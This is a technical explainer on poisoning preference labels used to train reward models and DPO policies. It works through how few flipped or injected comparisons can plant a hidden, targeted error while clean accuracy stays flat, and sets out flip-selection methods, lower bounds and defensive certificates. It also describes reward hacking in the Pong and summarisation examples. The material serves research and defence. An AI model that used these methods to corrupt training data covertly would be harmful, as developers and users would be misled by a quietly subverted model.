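# Poisoned preference labels and hidden errors in learned rewards

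## How comparisons become a reward, and where an attacker can enter

Preference-based reward learning gives an AI system a goal that nobody can write down as a formula. People repeatedly say which of two outcomes is better, and a training program fits a scoring function to their answers. Further training then adjusts the system's behaviour to earn high scores. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues scaled the method up to modern neural networks. In one demonstration, a simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons of video clips, which took less than an hour to make. Companies that build chatbots have since used the same approach to make their models more helpful and less harmful.

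The answers are training data, and someone who tampers with them can change what the system learns. Security researchers call this data poisoning. An attacker may do better to corrupt the scoring function for only a few chosen outcomes (a targeted error) and leave the other scores as they were, so that the people who test the system see nothing wrong.

### From a label to a score

A comparison consists of two outcomes and a label marking which is better. For a language model, the outcomes are two responses to the same prompt. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI collected such data for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and OpenAI split each ranking into all its pairs, which gave 6 comparisons for four responses and 36 for nine. OpenAI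 then trained a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number.

A label gives an order and no distance, so something has to connect labels to numbers. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that the chance of preferring response A to response B depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

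Chess ratings work the same way, as Christiano and colleagues point out: the difference between two players' Elo points gives an estimate of who will win. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded labels most probable, which means minimising

$$L = -\sum \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the response that the label marks as better and $y_l$ the other one.

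Suppose a user asks about a mole that has changed shape. Response A recommends seeing a doctor and currently scores 2. Response B recommends waiting and scores 1. The gap is 1, so the predicted chance that a person prefers A is σ(1), or 0.73. If the label favours A, this comparison adds −ln 0.73 = 0.31 to the loss, and training widens the gap a little. If someone has reversed the label, the same pair adds −ln 0.27 = 1.31, and training narrows the gap.

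The size of the push equals the probability the model had assigned to the opposite label, which is 0.27 for the honest label and 0.73 for the reversed one. With a gap of 3, the figures would be 0.05 and 0.95. A label that contradicts a large gap in scores therefore produces a large push, though never larger than 1, and every honest comparison of similar responses pushes the scores back.

The reward model's predictions depend only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt changes none of them. To promote a response, an attacker has to raise its score above those of its rivals. The scores also come from shared parameters rather than a separate entry for each response, so reversing the label on the mole question can shift the scores of other medical answers that no annotator compared.

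### From a score to a policy

The policy is the model that actually answers users. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers normally subtract a penalty for drifting away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the model as it stood before this stage, so that the quantity to maximise becomes

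$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

with β setting the strength of the penalty. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, give as one reason for the penalty that it keeps the policy in the range where the reward model is still valid. People have mostly left the loop by this point. Ouyang and colleagues ran the stage on 31,000 prompts without any human labels, so a wrong score could act on the policy with nobody there to contradict it.

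Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a known result: the policy that maximises the penalised reward is $\pi(y\mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}/Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. Computing $Z(x)$ is very expensive, because it sums over every possible response, but it depends on the prompt alone and cancels as soon as Bradley–Terry subtracts one score from the other. Each response $y$ now has an implied score, $s(y) = \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and what remains is a loss on the policy itself:

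$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\sum \log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big)$$

If training has doubled the probability of one response and halved that of the other, then with β = 0.1 the implied score gap is 0.1 × ln 4, or about 0.14. A reversed label swaps the two responses in this formula just as it does in the reward model's loss, but here it affects the answering model directly. The developer also has no reward model to examine before training the answering model.

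### What an attacker can change, know and want

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The same categories apply to attacks on preference data, but a fourth is needed for what has to stay unnoticed.

An attacker can poison preference data in two main ways. In a label flip, the attacker reverses the label of an existing comparison and changes nothing else. In an injection, the attacker adds new comparisons and may choose the prompts, responses and labels. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, allow only flips, reasoning that the developer usually fixes the outcomes in advance and an annotator merely picks between them. They also cap the number of flips to reflect practical limits, since fake accounts take effort to create,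 malware reaches only some users' devices, and bribing hired annotators costs money. Flips restrict the attacker more than injections do. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, note that the attacker can use only pairs already in the dataset, and that the effect of a single flip on the final policy is hard to predict.

Attackers differ in what they know about the data and about the model. A white-box attacker knows the network's architecture, the full dataset, or both. A black-box attacker may see and alter only part of the data, and may have to plan the attack on a stand-in model and hope it works on the real one. In *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of poisoning research, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) defend white-box assumptions, which often look unrealistic, as a worst case that is particularly useful for judging defences. These assumptions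 are more realistic for preference data than they sound, because many of the datasets are public.

The main goals here are promotion, demotion and backdoors. Wu and colleagues define promotion as raising the chance that a target scores at least as high as an outcome drawn at random from future comparisons. A seller might want this for a product in a recommendation system. Demotion lowers that chance, and their example is a chatbot that stops offering vaccine information when someone asks about an infectious disease. A backdoor produces the error only when the input contains a trigger, a feature such as a particular phrase, and the scores look normal otherwise. An attacker who can only flip labels has to find a usable trigger already in the data. Yang and colleagues study a more ambitious attacker, who picks an entire target policy and looks for the smallest set of flips that brings the trained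 policy close to it.

The usual measure of whether an attack would go unnoticed is clean accuracy, the share of unpoisoned test comparisons that the reward model orders the way the human label does. It's a weak test for a targeted error. If a reward model gets 72% of 5,000 test comparisons right and an attack makes it get ten more wrong, accuracy falls by 0.2 percentage points, while the choice of test comparisons alone produces a standard error of about 0.6 points. Wu and colleagues argue that even a drop of more than ten points need not discredit the data, because an observer could attribute it to disagreement between people. That seems too generous to the attacker, since a team that retrains its reward model regularly would probably notice such a drop. But a targeted attack doesn't need to cause a drop anywhere near that large.

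### Why a hostile label can pass for a taste

Many preference labels can't be checked the way ordinary classification labels often can. If someone tags a photograph of a stop sign as a speed limit, a second person can look at the photograph and see the mistake. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual votes in two datasets where several annotators had judged each pair of responses. After setting aside cases with only ties or slight preferences, it found that annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. Carelessness explained little of this disagreement. More than 75% of the disagreements involved things like length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt, whereas factual errors and broken outputs contributed to 14% and 24% of the sampled cases.

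Trained and screened annotators agree somewhat more often, but they still disagree too often for a dissenting label to be suspicious. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. When Ziegler and colleagues picked the best of four texts in a task they had designed themselves, they agreed about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They concluded that this ambiguity makes it hard to spot problematic labelers quickly.

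The Bradley–Terry model has the same tolerance. At a score gap of 1, it predicts that 27% of honest labels will favor the lower-scoring response, and even at a gap of 3, it predicts 5%. Christiano and colleagues increased this tolerance by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time, so the probability of either label never falls below 5%, however large the score gap.

Wu and colleagues infer from this that even manual screening can't reliably identify poisoned labels. The inference is strongest for close calls and matters of style, and weaker where one response contains a plain falsehood or instructions for hurting someone, since most reviewers would agree on those and a reversed label would look odd. An attacker who can choose which pairs to mislabel can avoid the odd-looking ones, or spread them over several accounts. Test questions can also miss poisoned labels. Scale AI,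 which supplied labels to Ziegler and colleagues, mixed in questions on which trusted labelers had already agreed, and dropped workers who did badly on them. A worker who answers honestly on everything except one topic would pass this check.

Reward models also tend not to reflect disagreement among annotators. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models predict about as strong a preference on pairs that divided annotators as on pairs where everyone agreed. A large gap between two responses' scores is therefore poor evidence that annotators agreed.

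### Poisoning, noise and reward hacking

Random labelling errors are spread across all the comparisons. Suppose 80% of people prefer A to B and 10% of all labels are reversed by accident. The recorded share for A falls to 74%, which shrinks the score gap but leaves the order unchanged. With enough data, the order in principle survives any rate of random reversal below one half. Deliberate flips don't average out this way because the attacker chooses which labels to reverse. If 10 comparisons out of 1,000 involve the target, ten accidental flips will reverse an average of 0.1 target comparisons, while ten deliberate flips can reverse all ten. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) observes that earlier work on robust preference learning mainly addresses random noise or shifts in the data, so a method's good performance against noise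 doesn't show that it can withstand an attacker.

Reward hacking happens when a policy finds behaviour that earns a high score from a flawed reward model. It can happen without an attacker or false labels. Christiano and colleagues saw a case in the video game Pong when they collected comparisons only at the start of training. The reward model captured only part of the goal, so the agent avoided losing points but didn't try to score any, which led to extremely long rallies.

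The summarisation models of Ziegler and colleagues are a subtler example. They copied whole sentences from the source, 98% of the time on news articles, and labelers preferred their summaries to the human-written reference in 84% of cases. The researchers suspected that some labelers checked for copying because it was a quick way to confirm accuracy. The labels were sincere, but they trained the models to copy rather than to summarise well.

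Whether an oversight or an attacker caused the error affects the remedy. In Pong, fresh comparisons of the agent's current behavior solved the problem. Against poisoning, fresh comparisons help only if the attacker doesn't supply some of them too. Policy training can look the same in both cases, because it reinforces whatever the reward model scores highly.

Ziegler and colleagues produced the effect by accident when a coding mistake reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty. Overnight, the policy learned to write fluent, sexually explicit text whatever the starting point. The error was obvious as soon as someone looked because it affected every output, but an error confined to a few outcomes might not be.

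### Rates and counts

Papers often measure the size of an attack by its poisoning rate, which is the share of comparisons that are poisoned. The same rate can mean very different amounts of work for the attacker.

| Data | Size | 0.5% of it |
|---|---|---|
| Backflip robot, Christiano and colleagues | 900 comparisons | 4 or 5 |
| One Atari game, Christiano and colleagues | 5,500 comparisons | about 28 |
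| Safety dataset attacked by Wu and colleagues | about 30,000 pairs | about 150 |
| Summarisation, Ziegler and colleagues | 60,000 choices among four | 300 |
| InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues | 33,000 ranked prompts, or roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons | 165 rankings, or roughly 1,000 to 6,000 comparisons |

The InstructGPT row also shows why it matters whether poisoned labels are counted as comparisons or rankings. Thousands of poisoned comparisons could come from only 165 rankings, which is a fifth of what one contractor produced if the 40 contractors shared the work evenly.

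The poisoning rate over the whole dataset also doesn't show how much of the relevant evidence the attacker controls. An attacker who flips 50 of 100,000 comparisons has poisoned only 0.05% of the dataset. But if only 60 comparisons bear on the target and the 50 flips are among them, the attacker has flipped most of the relevant labels in the reward model's training data.

Findings differ on whether an attacker needs more poisoned data as the dataset grows. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in language models during pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. The number of documents required hardly changed as the training data grew from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. But Yang and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Nika and colleagues in which an attacker who injects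 comparisons to mislead RLHF needs a number that grows in proportion to the original dataset. A plausible explanation is that clean data seldom contain a backdoor's trigger and so do little to counteract it, whereas an attacker who wants to change the policy as a whole has to outweigh every honest comparison that disagrees.

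## How many flipped labels a given error needs

The number of flipped labels needed to cause an error depends on how many comparisons are relevant to it and how strongly they favour the honest answer. The total size of the dataset matters much less.

### Twelve labels in ten thousand

Suppose a linear reward model scores a response by adding up weighted features, including a rare one for whether the response recommends a particular food supplement. The developer has 10,000 comparisons. In 20 of them, the two responses differ only in this feature, and people preferred the response without it 16 times. In the other 9,980, the feature has the same value in both responses, so it cancels out of the score gap and those comparisons provide no information about its weight, $w$.

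Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a person prefers the response with the feature is $\sigma(w)$. The 20 comparisons contribute $-4\ln\sigma(w) - 16\ln\sigma(-w)$ to the loss, which is smallest when the predicted share matches the recorded one, 4 in 20. That gives $w = \ln(4/16) = -1.39$. Each flip moves one label from the 16 to the 4, so after $k$ flips

$$w = \ln\frac{4+k}{16-k}$$

| Flips | Labels for and against | Fitted weight | Predicted share preferring the feature |
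|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 and 16 | −1.39 | 20% |
| 3 | 7 and 13 | −0.62 | 35% |
| 6 | 10 and 10 | 0 | 50% |
| 7 | 11 and 9 | +0.20 | 55% |
| 12 | 16 and 4 | +1.39 | 80% |
| 15 | 19 and 1 | +2.94 | 95% |

Flipping seven labels makes the feature's weight positive, and flipping twelve reverses the honest preference at equal strength. Those twelve labels are 0.12% of the dataset but 60% of the evidence about the feature. On 10,000 new comparisons with the same mix, the poisoned model would get 12 more wrong than the honest one, a drop in clean accuracy too small to distinguish from chance variation in the test.

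More generally, if $m$ comparisons bear on the feature, a share $p$ of them favours it and the attacker wants a share $q$, the attacker must flip $m(q-p)$ labels. This number does not depend directly on the size of the whole dataset. If the developer collects another 990,000 comparisons, none involving the supplement, twelve flips still suffice, now 0.0012% of the data. If the new comparisons have the same mix as the old ones, 2,000 of the million bear on the feature and the attacker needs 1,200 flips, which is 0.12% again. As the dataset grows, an attack can therefore need a constant number of flips or a constant rate, depending on what the added data cover.

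The other quantity in the formula is the distance from $p$ to $q$. When people are almost evenly split, flipping one or two labels can reverse the result even with thousands of comparisons. Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers, is close to this case. It ranks chatbots by Bradley–Terry scores fitted to the votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the order. Their method estimates each vote's influence, drops the most influential votes and refits the scores exactly. Every reversal it reports is therefore real, though it may miss others.

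Dropping 0.003% of the votes was enough to change the top-ranked model. That would be one or two votes in a dataset of about 50,000, the size used to time the method. How easily a ranking changed depended on the margins between scores. Rankings from MT-bench, a smaller test with expert annotators and carefully written prompts, were harder to change.

Deleting a comparison has less effect than flipping it. In the supplement example, an attacker could make the weight positive by flipping seven labels, but one who could only delete labels would need to delete 13 of the 16.

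### Every flip shifts the gradient by a fixed amount

Real comparisons rarely differ in one feature alone, so the attacker can't just count votes. In their paper on efficient attacks, Yang and colleagues found a property of label flips that handles many features at once. They proved it for DPO with a log-linear policy, which has the form

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x) \propto e^{\theta\cdot\psi(x,y)}$$

Here $\psi(x,y)$ is a fixed list of numbers describing the prompt and response, and $\theta$ is the list of weights that training adjusts. A developer gets such a policy by freezing a language model and training only a linear layer on top of it.

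Write $d = \psi(x,y_w) - \psi(x,y_l)$ for the difference in features between the preferred response and the other one. DPO compares the two responses' probabilities, so the sums that normalise them cancel, and the implied score gap is $z = \beta\, d\cdot(\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}})$. The comparison adds $-\ln\sigma(z)$ to the loss, and the gradient of that term is

$$-\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(z)\big)\,d$$

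A flip swaps the two responses, which changes the sign of both $d$ and $z$. The gradient becomes $+\beta\,\sigma(z)\,d$. Subtracting the old gradient from the new one gives

$$\beta\,\sigma(z)\,d + \beta\,\big(1-\sigma(z)\big)\,d = \beta d$$

The change that a flip makes to the gradient does not depend on the current weights $\theta$. In the example of the changing mole, a flip removes a push of 0.27 and adds one of 0.73 in the other direction, for a total change of 1, and the total is the same at every other score gap. An attacker who knows the features can therefore calculate, before training begins, how each possible flip would change the gradient.

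Yang and colleagues show that the same identity, without $\beta$, holds for a linear reward model trained in the ordinary way, so it covers the supplement example.

### Choosing flips that add up to a target

Training settles where the gradient of the total loss is zero. Yang and colleagues include a quadratic penalty for moving away from the reference weights, which ensures that there is only one such point. Suppose the attacker wants training to settle at weights $\theta^\dagger$. With honest labels the gradient there is some nonzero vector $g^\dagger$, which would drive training away again. Flipping a set $F$ of comparisons adds $\beta d_i$ for each one, so the attacker has to choose flips for which

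$$\sum_{i\in F} \beta d_i = -g^\dagger$$

and wants the smallest set that does it. The attack has become a problem of choosing vectors from a fixed list so that they sum to a target.

In the supplement example, the honest gradient at $w = +1.39$ is $20 \times 0.8 - 4 = 12$. Flipping one of the 16 unfavourable labels shifts the gradient by −1, so the attacker needs 12 flips to bring it to zero. At $w = 0$ the honest gradient is 6, so six flips bring the weight to zero and a seventh makes it positive, as in the table.

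With many features, the sum has to match in every direction at once, and flips chosen for their effect on one weight will also change others. But the match doesn't have to be exact. Yang and colleagues prove that if the leftover gradient has length at most $\varepsilon$, the trained weights end up within $\varepsilon/c$ of the target, where $c$ is the smallest curvature of the loss in any direction. Curvature measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from its minimum.

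The curvature for the supplement feature starts at $20 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 = 3.2$. Suppose that 5,000 comparisons differ by one unit of length and the model predicts their labels with a typical confidence of 73%. The curvature for length is then about 985. A leftover gradient of 12 on the length weight would move it by about 0.01, whereas a gradient of 12 moved the supplement weight from −1.39 to +1.39. The attacker therefore has less need to avoid side effects on features that vary across thousands of comparisons than on other rare features.

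### Lower bounds and certificates

The fixed shift also limits what a given number of flips can do. Yang and colleagues assume that no feature vector is longer than 1, so two of them differ by at most 2 and one flip moves the gradient by at most $2\beta$. An exact attack therefore needs at least

$$|F| \ge \frac{\lVert g^\dagger\rVert}{2\beta}$$

flips, and an attack with tolerance $\varepsilon$ needs at least $(\lVert g^\dagger\rVert-\varepsilon)/2\beta$. The example, where $\beta$ is 1, gives a bound of 6 against a true figure of 12, because its responses differ by 1 and not by the maximum of 2.

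In the formula, a small $\beta$ weakens each flip, which protects the developer if $g^\dagger$ stays the same. But the part of $g^\dagger$ that comes from the comparisons also has a factor of $\beta$. If the attacker's goal in the supplement example is a given gap in implied scores, the factors cancel and the attacker needs twelve flips for any $\beta$.

Yang and colleagues also state, without a proof, that deciding whether any set of flips reaches the target is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. The claim is plausible because, with a single feature and comparisons that differ by arbitrary amounts, the task looks like the subset-sum problem, the standard hard problem of finding which numbers on a list add up to a given total. But NP-hardness is weak protection, because many cases can still be easy, including the supplement example, and the attacker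 only has to get close to the target.

Two certificates are more useful to a defender. Put the shifts $\beta d_i$ side by side as the columns of a matrix $V$. No set of $K$ flips can bring the leftover gradient down to $\varepsilon$ if either of these holds:

$$\lVert g^\dagger\rVert - \varepsilon > \sqrt{K}\,\lVert V\rVert$$

$$\big(\lVert g^\dagger\rVert - \varepsilon\big)^2 > B^2\big(K + \mu K(K-1)\big)$$

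In the first, $\lVert V\rVert$ is the largest factor by which $V$ can stretch a vector. A vector with $K$ ones and zeros elsewhere has length $\sqrt K$, so $K$ flips can't produce a shift longer than $\sqrt K\,\lVert V\rVert$. In the second, $B$ is the length of the longest shift from a single flip, and $\mu$, the coherence, is the largest absolute cosine between any two such shifts. The squared length of the sum of $K$ shifts has $K$ terms of at most $B^2$ and $K(K-1)$ cross terms of at most $\mu B^2$.

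For the 20 relevant comparisons with $\varepsilon = 0$, the first certificate rules out attacks of up to seven flips, since $\lVert V\rVert = \sqrt{20}$ and $12^2/20 = 7.2$. The second rules out up to eleven flips but not twelve, because all 20 shifts lie along one line, so $\mu = 1$ and the condition becomes $144 > K^2$. If shifts of the same length were all at right angles, $\mu$ would be 0 and a target gradient of length 12 would take at least 144 flips. Large groups of similar comparisons therefore help an attacker, because flips among them reinforce one another.

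Failing a certificate does not mean that an attack exists. Each certificate concerns one target, and the developer doesn't know which target the attacker has in mind. The developer can calculate $\lVert V\rVert$, $B$ and $\mu$ from suspect data, because they are the same whichever way the labels point, but $g^\dagger$ depends on the honest labels.

In their later paper on defences, Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by using only the length of each shift. They remove the $K$ comparisons whose flips could move the gradient most, without trying to tell which labels are false. For the average loss over $N$ comparisons, they prove that the remaining gradient error is at most the bias from discarding good data plus $K\delta/(N-K)$. The bias is at most $4\beta K/N$, and $\delta$ is the largest shift among the comparisons they keep.

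This guarantee is weak for rare features. If other comparisons in the supplement example have larger feature differences, the method discards those and keeps the 20 that matter. Twelve surviving flips then change the average gradient by only about 0.0012. But the guarantee on the weights divides by the smallest curvature, which for the supplement feature is at most 0.0005 in the average loss. The weight could therefore move by 2.4 or more within the guarantee, and a move of 1.39 is enough to bring it to zero. The paper acknowledges that the curvature can be very small and proposes a stronger quadratic penalty, which raises the curvature but biases the policy even without an attack.

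### Finding the flips, and what the tests assume

Yang and colleagues give two methods of searching for the flips. The greedy method repeatedly picks the comparison whose shift lines up best with the remaining target and subtracts that shift, until no flips remain or the result is close enough to the target. The lattice method searches for a point near the target on a grid of whole-number combinations of the shifts, and penalizes using any comparison more than once. The computation the lattice method needs grows quickly with the number of comparisons.

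The lattice and greedy methods were both tested on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, with each response described by 768 numbers from a frozen language model. In a set of 50 comparisons, both methods found all seven flips of a planted attack, the lattice method in 0.69 seconds and the greedy method in about 0.0001 seconds. In these experiments, retraining on the flipped labels gave a policy at a distance of about 0.22 from the clean policy and about 0.01 from the target policy.

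Each target was "planted", meaning that the researchers first picked the flips at random and then defined the target as the policy those flips would produce. The experiments show that an attacker can recover a small set of flips when one exists, but not that seven flips in 50, or ten in 401 (the larger size tested), could produce a target someone would want, such as a model that promotes a product.

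The theory also assumes that the attacker knows the features exactly and that training leaves them fixed. In a neural policy that trains all its layers, the effective features change during training. A flip still has an exact effect on the gradient at any given moment, but that effect depends on the current weights. An attacker can choose flips that make the gradient zero at the target, so training could stop there, but the theory doesn't guarantee that training reaches it. In RLHF, the result covers only the reward model, and the policy is trained in a further stage.

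### Getting the same error with fewer flips

An attacker who already has a set of flips that works may be using more than necessary. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, work out the cheapest labels that lead to the same reward. They too start from a linear reward on fixed features. For comparison $i$, let $p_i$ be the honest probability that the annotator prefers the first response, $p_i^A$ the probability under the attacker's original plan and $d_i$ the feature difference between the two responses. At the minimum of the Bradley–Terry loss, the fitted predictions $\hat p_i$ satisfy

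$$\sum_i d_i\, p_i = \sum_i d_i\, \hat p_i$$

The labels therefore affect the fitted reward only through the totals on the left, one for each feature, so any two sets of labels with the same totals produce the same reward model. In the supplement example, the total is the number of labels in favour of the supplement, so it doesn't matter which 12 of the 16 the attacker flips.

If $\zeta_i$ is the change the attacker makes to $p_i$, the cheapest attack solves

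$$\min_\zeta \sum_i |\zeta_i| \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i d_i\zeta_i = \sum_i d_i\,(p_i^A - p_i), \qquad 0 \le p_i+\zeta_i \le 1$$

The equality constraint is the same kind of vector sum that Yang and colleagues use, but here $\zeta_i$ may be a fraction, as if only some of the annotators for a comparison changed their answers. Allowing fractions turns a hard selection problem into a linear programme, which standard software solves even for large datasets.

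An attacker can reduce the number of flips by swapping some for others. One flip of a comparison whose options differ by 2 in some feature can replace two flips of comparisons whose options differ by 1, and flips that cancel each other can be dropped. The number of possible swaps depends on how far the comparisons outnumber the features. With 73,907 comparisons and 4,096 features, there are at least 69,811 independent directions in which the labels can change without affecting the fitted reward, as long as the labels stay between 0 and 1. If the features outnumber the comparisons, there are normally no such directions, so the attacker can't make these swaps.

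Kusaka and colleagues also give lower and upper bounds on the minimum number of flips. Let $u$ be the part of the planned label changes that affects the fitted reward, found by projecting the changes onto the directions that the features can detect. The minimum is at least $\lVert u\rVert_2^2/\lVert u\rVert_\infty$, the sum of the squared entries of $u$ divided by its largest absolute entry. In the supplement example, the projection spreads twelve flips evenly over the 20 comparisons, so each entry of $u$ is 0.6. The lower bound is then $20\times0.36/0.6 = 12$, so no choice of labels can produce the same error with fewer than twelve flips.

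The upper bound mixes $u$ with the original plan to keep every value between 0 and 1, and it never exceeds the number of flips in the original plan. On random synthetic data, the minimum fell between the lower bound and the sum of the absolute entries of $u$, which was three to four times the lower bound. The minimum dropped below the original number of flips once there were about five times as many comparisons as features.

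The researchers tested their programme on language models by running it on the output of RLHFPoison, an existing attack that flips 5% of the labels to make a model's answers longer. They then trained three models with DPO on each set of labels. The increases in answer length in the table are relative to a model trained on honest labels.

| Dataset and model | Comparisons per feature | Flips before and after | Saving | Longer answers before and after |
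|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-13b | 14 | 3,700 and 3,400 | 8.2% | 25% and 37% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-7b | 18 | 3,700 and 3,300 | 10.6% | 29% and 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 24 | 3,700 and 3,200 | 13.4% | 44% and 40% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-13b | 31 | 8,000 and 6,400 | 20.0% | 163% and 127% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-7b | 39 | 8,000 and 5,600 | 29.8% | 108% and 87% |
| HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 52 | 8,000 and 5,600 | 30.4% | 55% and 27% |

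In every row, the saving rises with the number of comparisons per feature, as the theory predicts. A third dataset had 3,820 comparisons, of which the researchers set aside a fifth for testing. Its features outnumbered the training comparisons, and the programme saved nothing.

However, the larger reductions in flips, on HH-RLHF, also weakened the attack. With Phi-3.5-mini, using 30% fewer flips halved its effect. The results on PKU-SafeRLHF, where the attack used 8–13% fewer flips, are better evidence that an attacker can flip fewer labels and keep the effect. Even the reduced attacks needed thousands of flips, compared with twelve in the supplement example. This difference is expected because the attacks aimed to change the length of answers in general, and a large part of the dataset bears on length.

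Suppose one fixed set of features can reproduce, on the given comparisons, every pattern of scores that a smaller set can produce, and both sets can express the attacker's target reward. The same analysis shows that attacking the smaller set then never takes more flipped labels than attacking the larger one. Each extra feature adds an equation that the flips must satisfy, which can only reduce the number of ways to choose them. This doesn't mean that small models are generally easier to poison than large ones, because two separately trained models seldom have features related in this way, and the small one may be unable to express the target.

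Kusaka and colleagues acknowledge that their theory makes simplifying assumptions. It lets the attacker set probabilities directly, but real labels are whole votes, so the method has to round its answer. In the synthetic tests with one annotator per comparison, rounding reduced the attack's effect by about a tenth when the dataset was large. The theory also assumes that training finds the best possible reward model and that the attacker knows what kind of function training will fit.

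The DPO experiments trained the whole language model, which violated the assumption of fixed features, and the programme used the features from before training. For such models, the researchers derive a worst-case bound in which the features change in the attacker's favour and only one equation remains. They consider this bound too pessimistic to describe real training.

### Adding comparisons instead of flipping them

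An attacker who injects comparisons leaves the honest ones in place and has to outvote them. In the supplement example, adding 13 labels in favour of the feature makes its weight positive, since $\ln(17/16)$ is just above zero. Reaching +1.39 takes 60 added labels, which bring the totals to 64 in favour and 16 against. Flipping existing labels takes only 7 and 12, respectively.

The larger the error an attacker wants, the more added labels it takes to match each flipped one. A flip always changes the gradient by one unit, but an added label changes it by one minus the probability the model already gives that label. At $w = +1.39$ the model predicts the attacker's answer with 80% probability, so each added label contributes 0.2 of a unit, and matching 12 flips takes $12/0.2 = 60$ added labels.

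Using a more extreme pair of responses helps an attacker only up to a point. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) analyses an attacker who can construct two responses with any difference in features. If an added comparison has a score gap of $t$ at the target weights, its contribution in the target's direction is proportional to $t/(1+e^t)$. This function peaks at about 0.278, when $t$ is roughly 1.28. A larger difference in features increases the contribution directly, but it also makes the label less surprising, which reduces the contribution. Beyond the peak, the reduction is the larger effect. In the supplement example, the ordinary pairs already have a gap of 1.39 at the target, so even ideal pairs would leave the count at 60.

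Nika and colleagues then ask how the number of added comparisons depends on the size $\bar n$ of the existing dataset. For RLHF with the usual drift penalty and single responses, they show that some attack succeeds with at most

$$\frac{\lambda\lVert\omega^\dagger\rVert^2 + 2\bar n\,\lVert\omega^\dagger\rVert}{0.278}$$

added comparisons (rounded up), where $\omega^\dagger$ are reward weights that lead to the target policy and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty on large reward weights. This is the growth in proportion to the dataset that Yang and colleagues cite as a requirement, but the formula is an upper limit: it says how many additions are enough.

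The limit can be very loose because it covers the worst case, in which every existing comparison counts against the attacker as much as possible. In the supplement example, with 10,000 comparisons and a weight of 1.39, the limit is about 100,000 additions, but 60 are enough.

Nika and colleagues also prove a lower bound for DPO, but it subtracts $\bar n$, so, as they point out, it is negative and rules nothing out once the dataset is large enough. They also find that DPO becomes harder to poison relative to RLHF as the target moves further from the reference policy, but this comparison is informative only when the target is far away or the existing dataset is small. Their analysis therefore doesn't establish that an attacker must add more comparisons as a dataset grows. The example suggests that the number needed grows with the evidence about the target, and so with the whole dataset only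 if that evidence grows too.

If none of the 10,000 comparisons differ in the supplement feature, flipping labels cannot move its weight from zero, but injecting new comparisons can. The attacker then has only the penalty on large weights to overcome. With $\lambda = 1$, seven injected comparisons give the feature a weight of about +1.39, however many unrelated comparisons the dataset contains.

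## How an attacker chooses which labels to flip

In the supplement example, an attacker could find the relevant comparisons by reading them, because one named feature set them apart. The features inside a neural reward model have no names and change during training, so the attacker needs another way to rank thousands of comparisons by how much flipping each one would help. Wu and colleagues tested two methods. A gradient attack estimates how each label affects the target's score. A rank-by-distance attack flips the comparisons whose losing outcome most resembles the target, and it often works as well as the gradient attack or better.

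### Estimating each label's effect

An attacker who wants to promote an outcome $c$ would like it to outscore as many others as possible. That number changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. Wu and colleagues use the target's lead over the average outcome instead:

$$U = r_\theta(c) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_j r_\theta(x_j)$$

The labels affect $U$ only through the trained parameters $\theta$. Training stops where the gradient of the loss is zero, and from that condition the attacker can work out how far $\theta$ would move if label $i$ changed by a small amount $\delta_i$, without retraining. Let $a$ be the gradient of $U$ with respect to $\theta$, and $s_i$ the change in the loss gradient per unit change in label $i$. Let $H$ be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that records how sharply the loss curves in every direction. Then

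$$\frac{\partial U}{\partial \delta_i} = -\,a\cdot H^{-1}s_i$$

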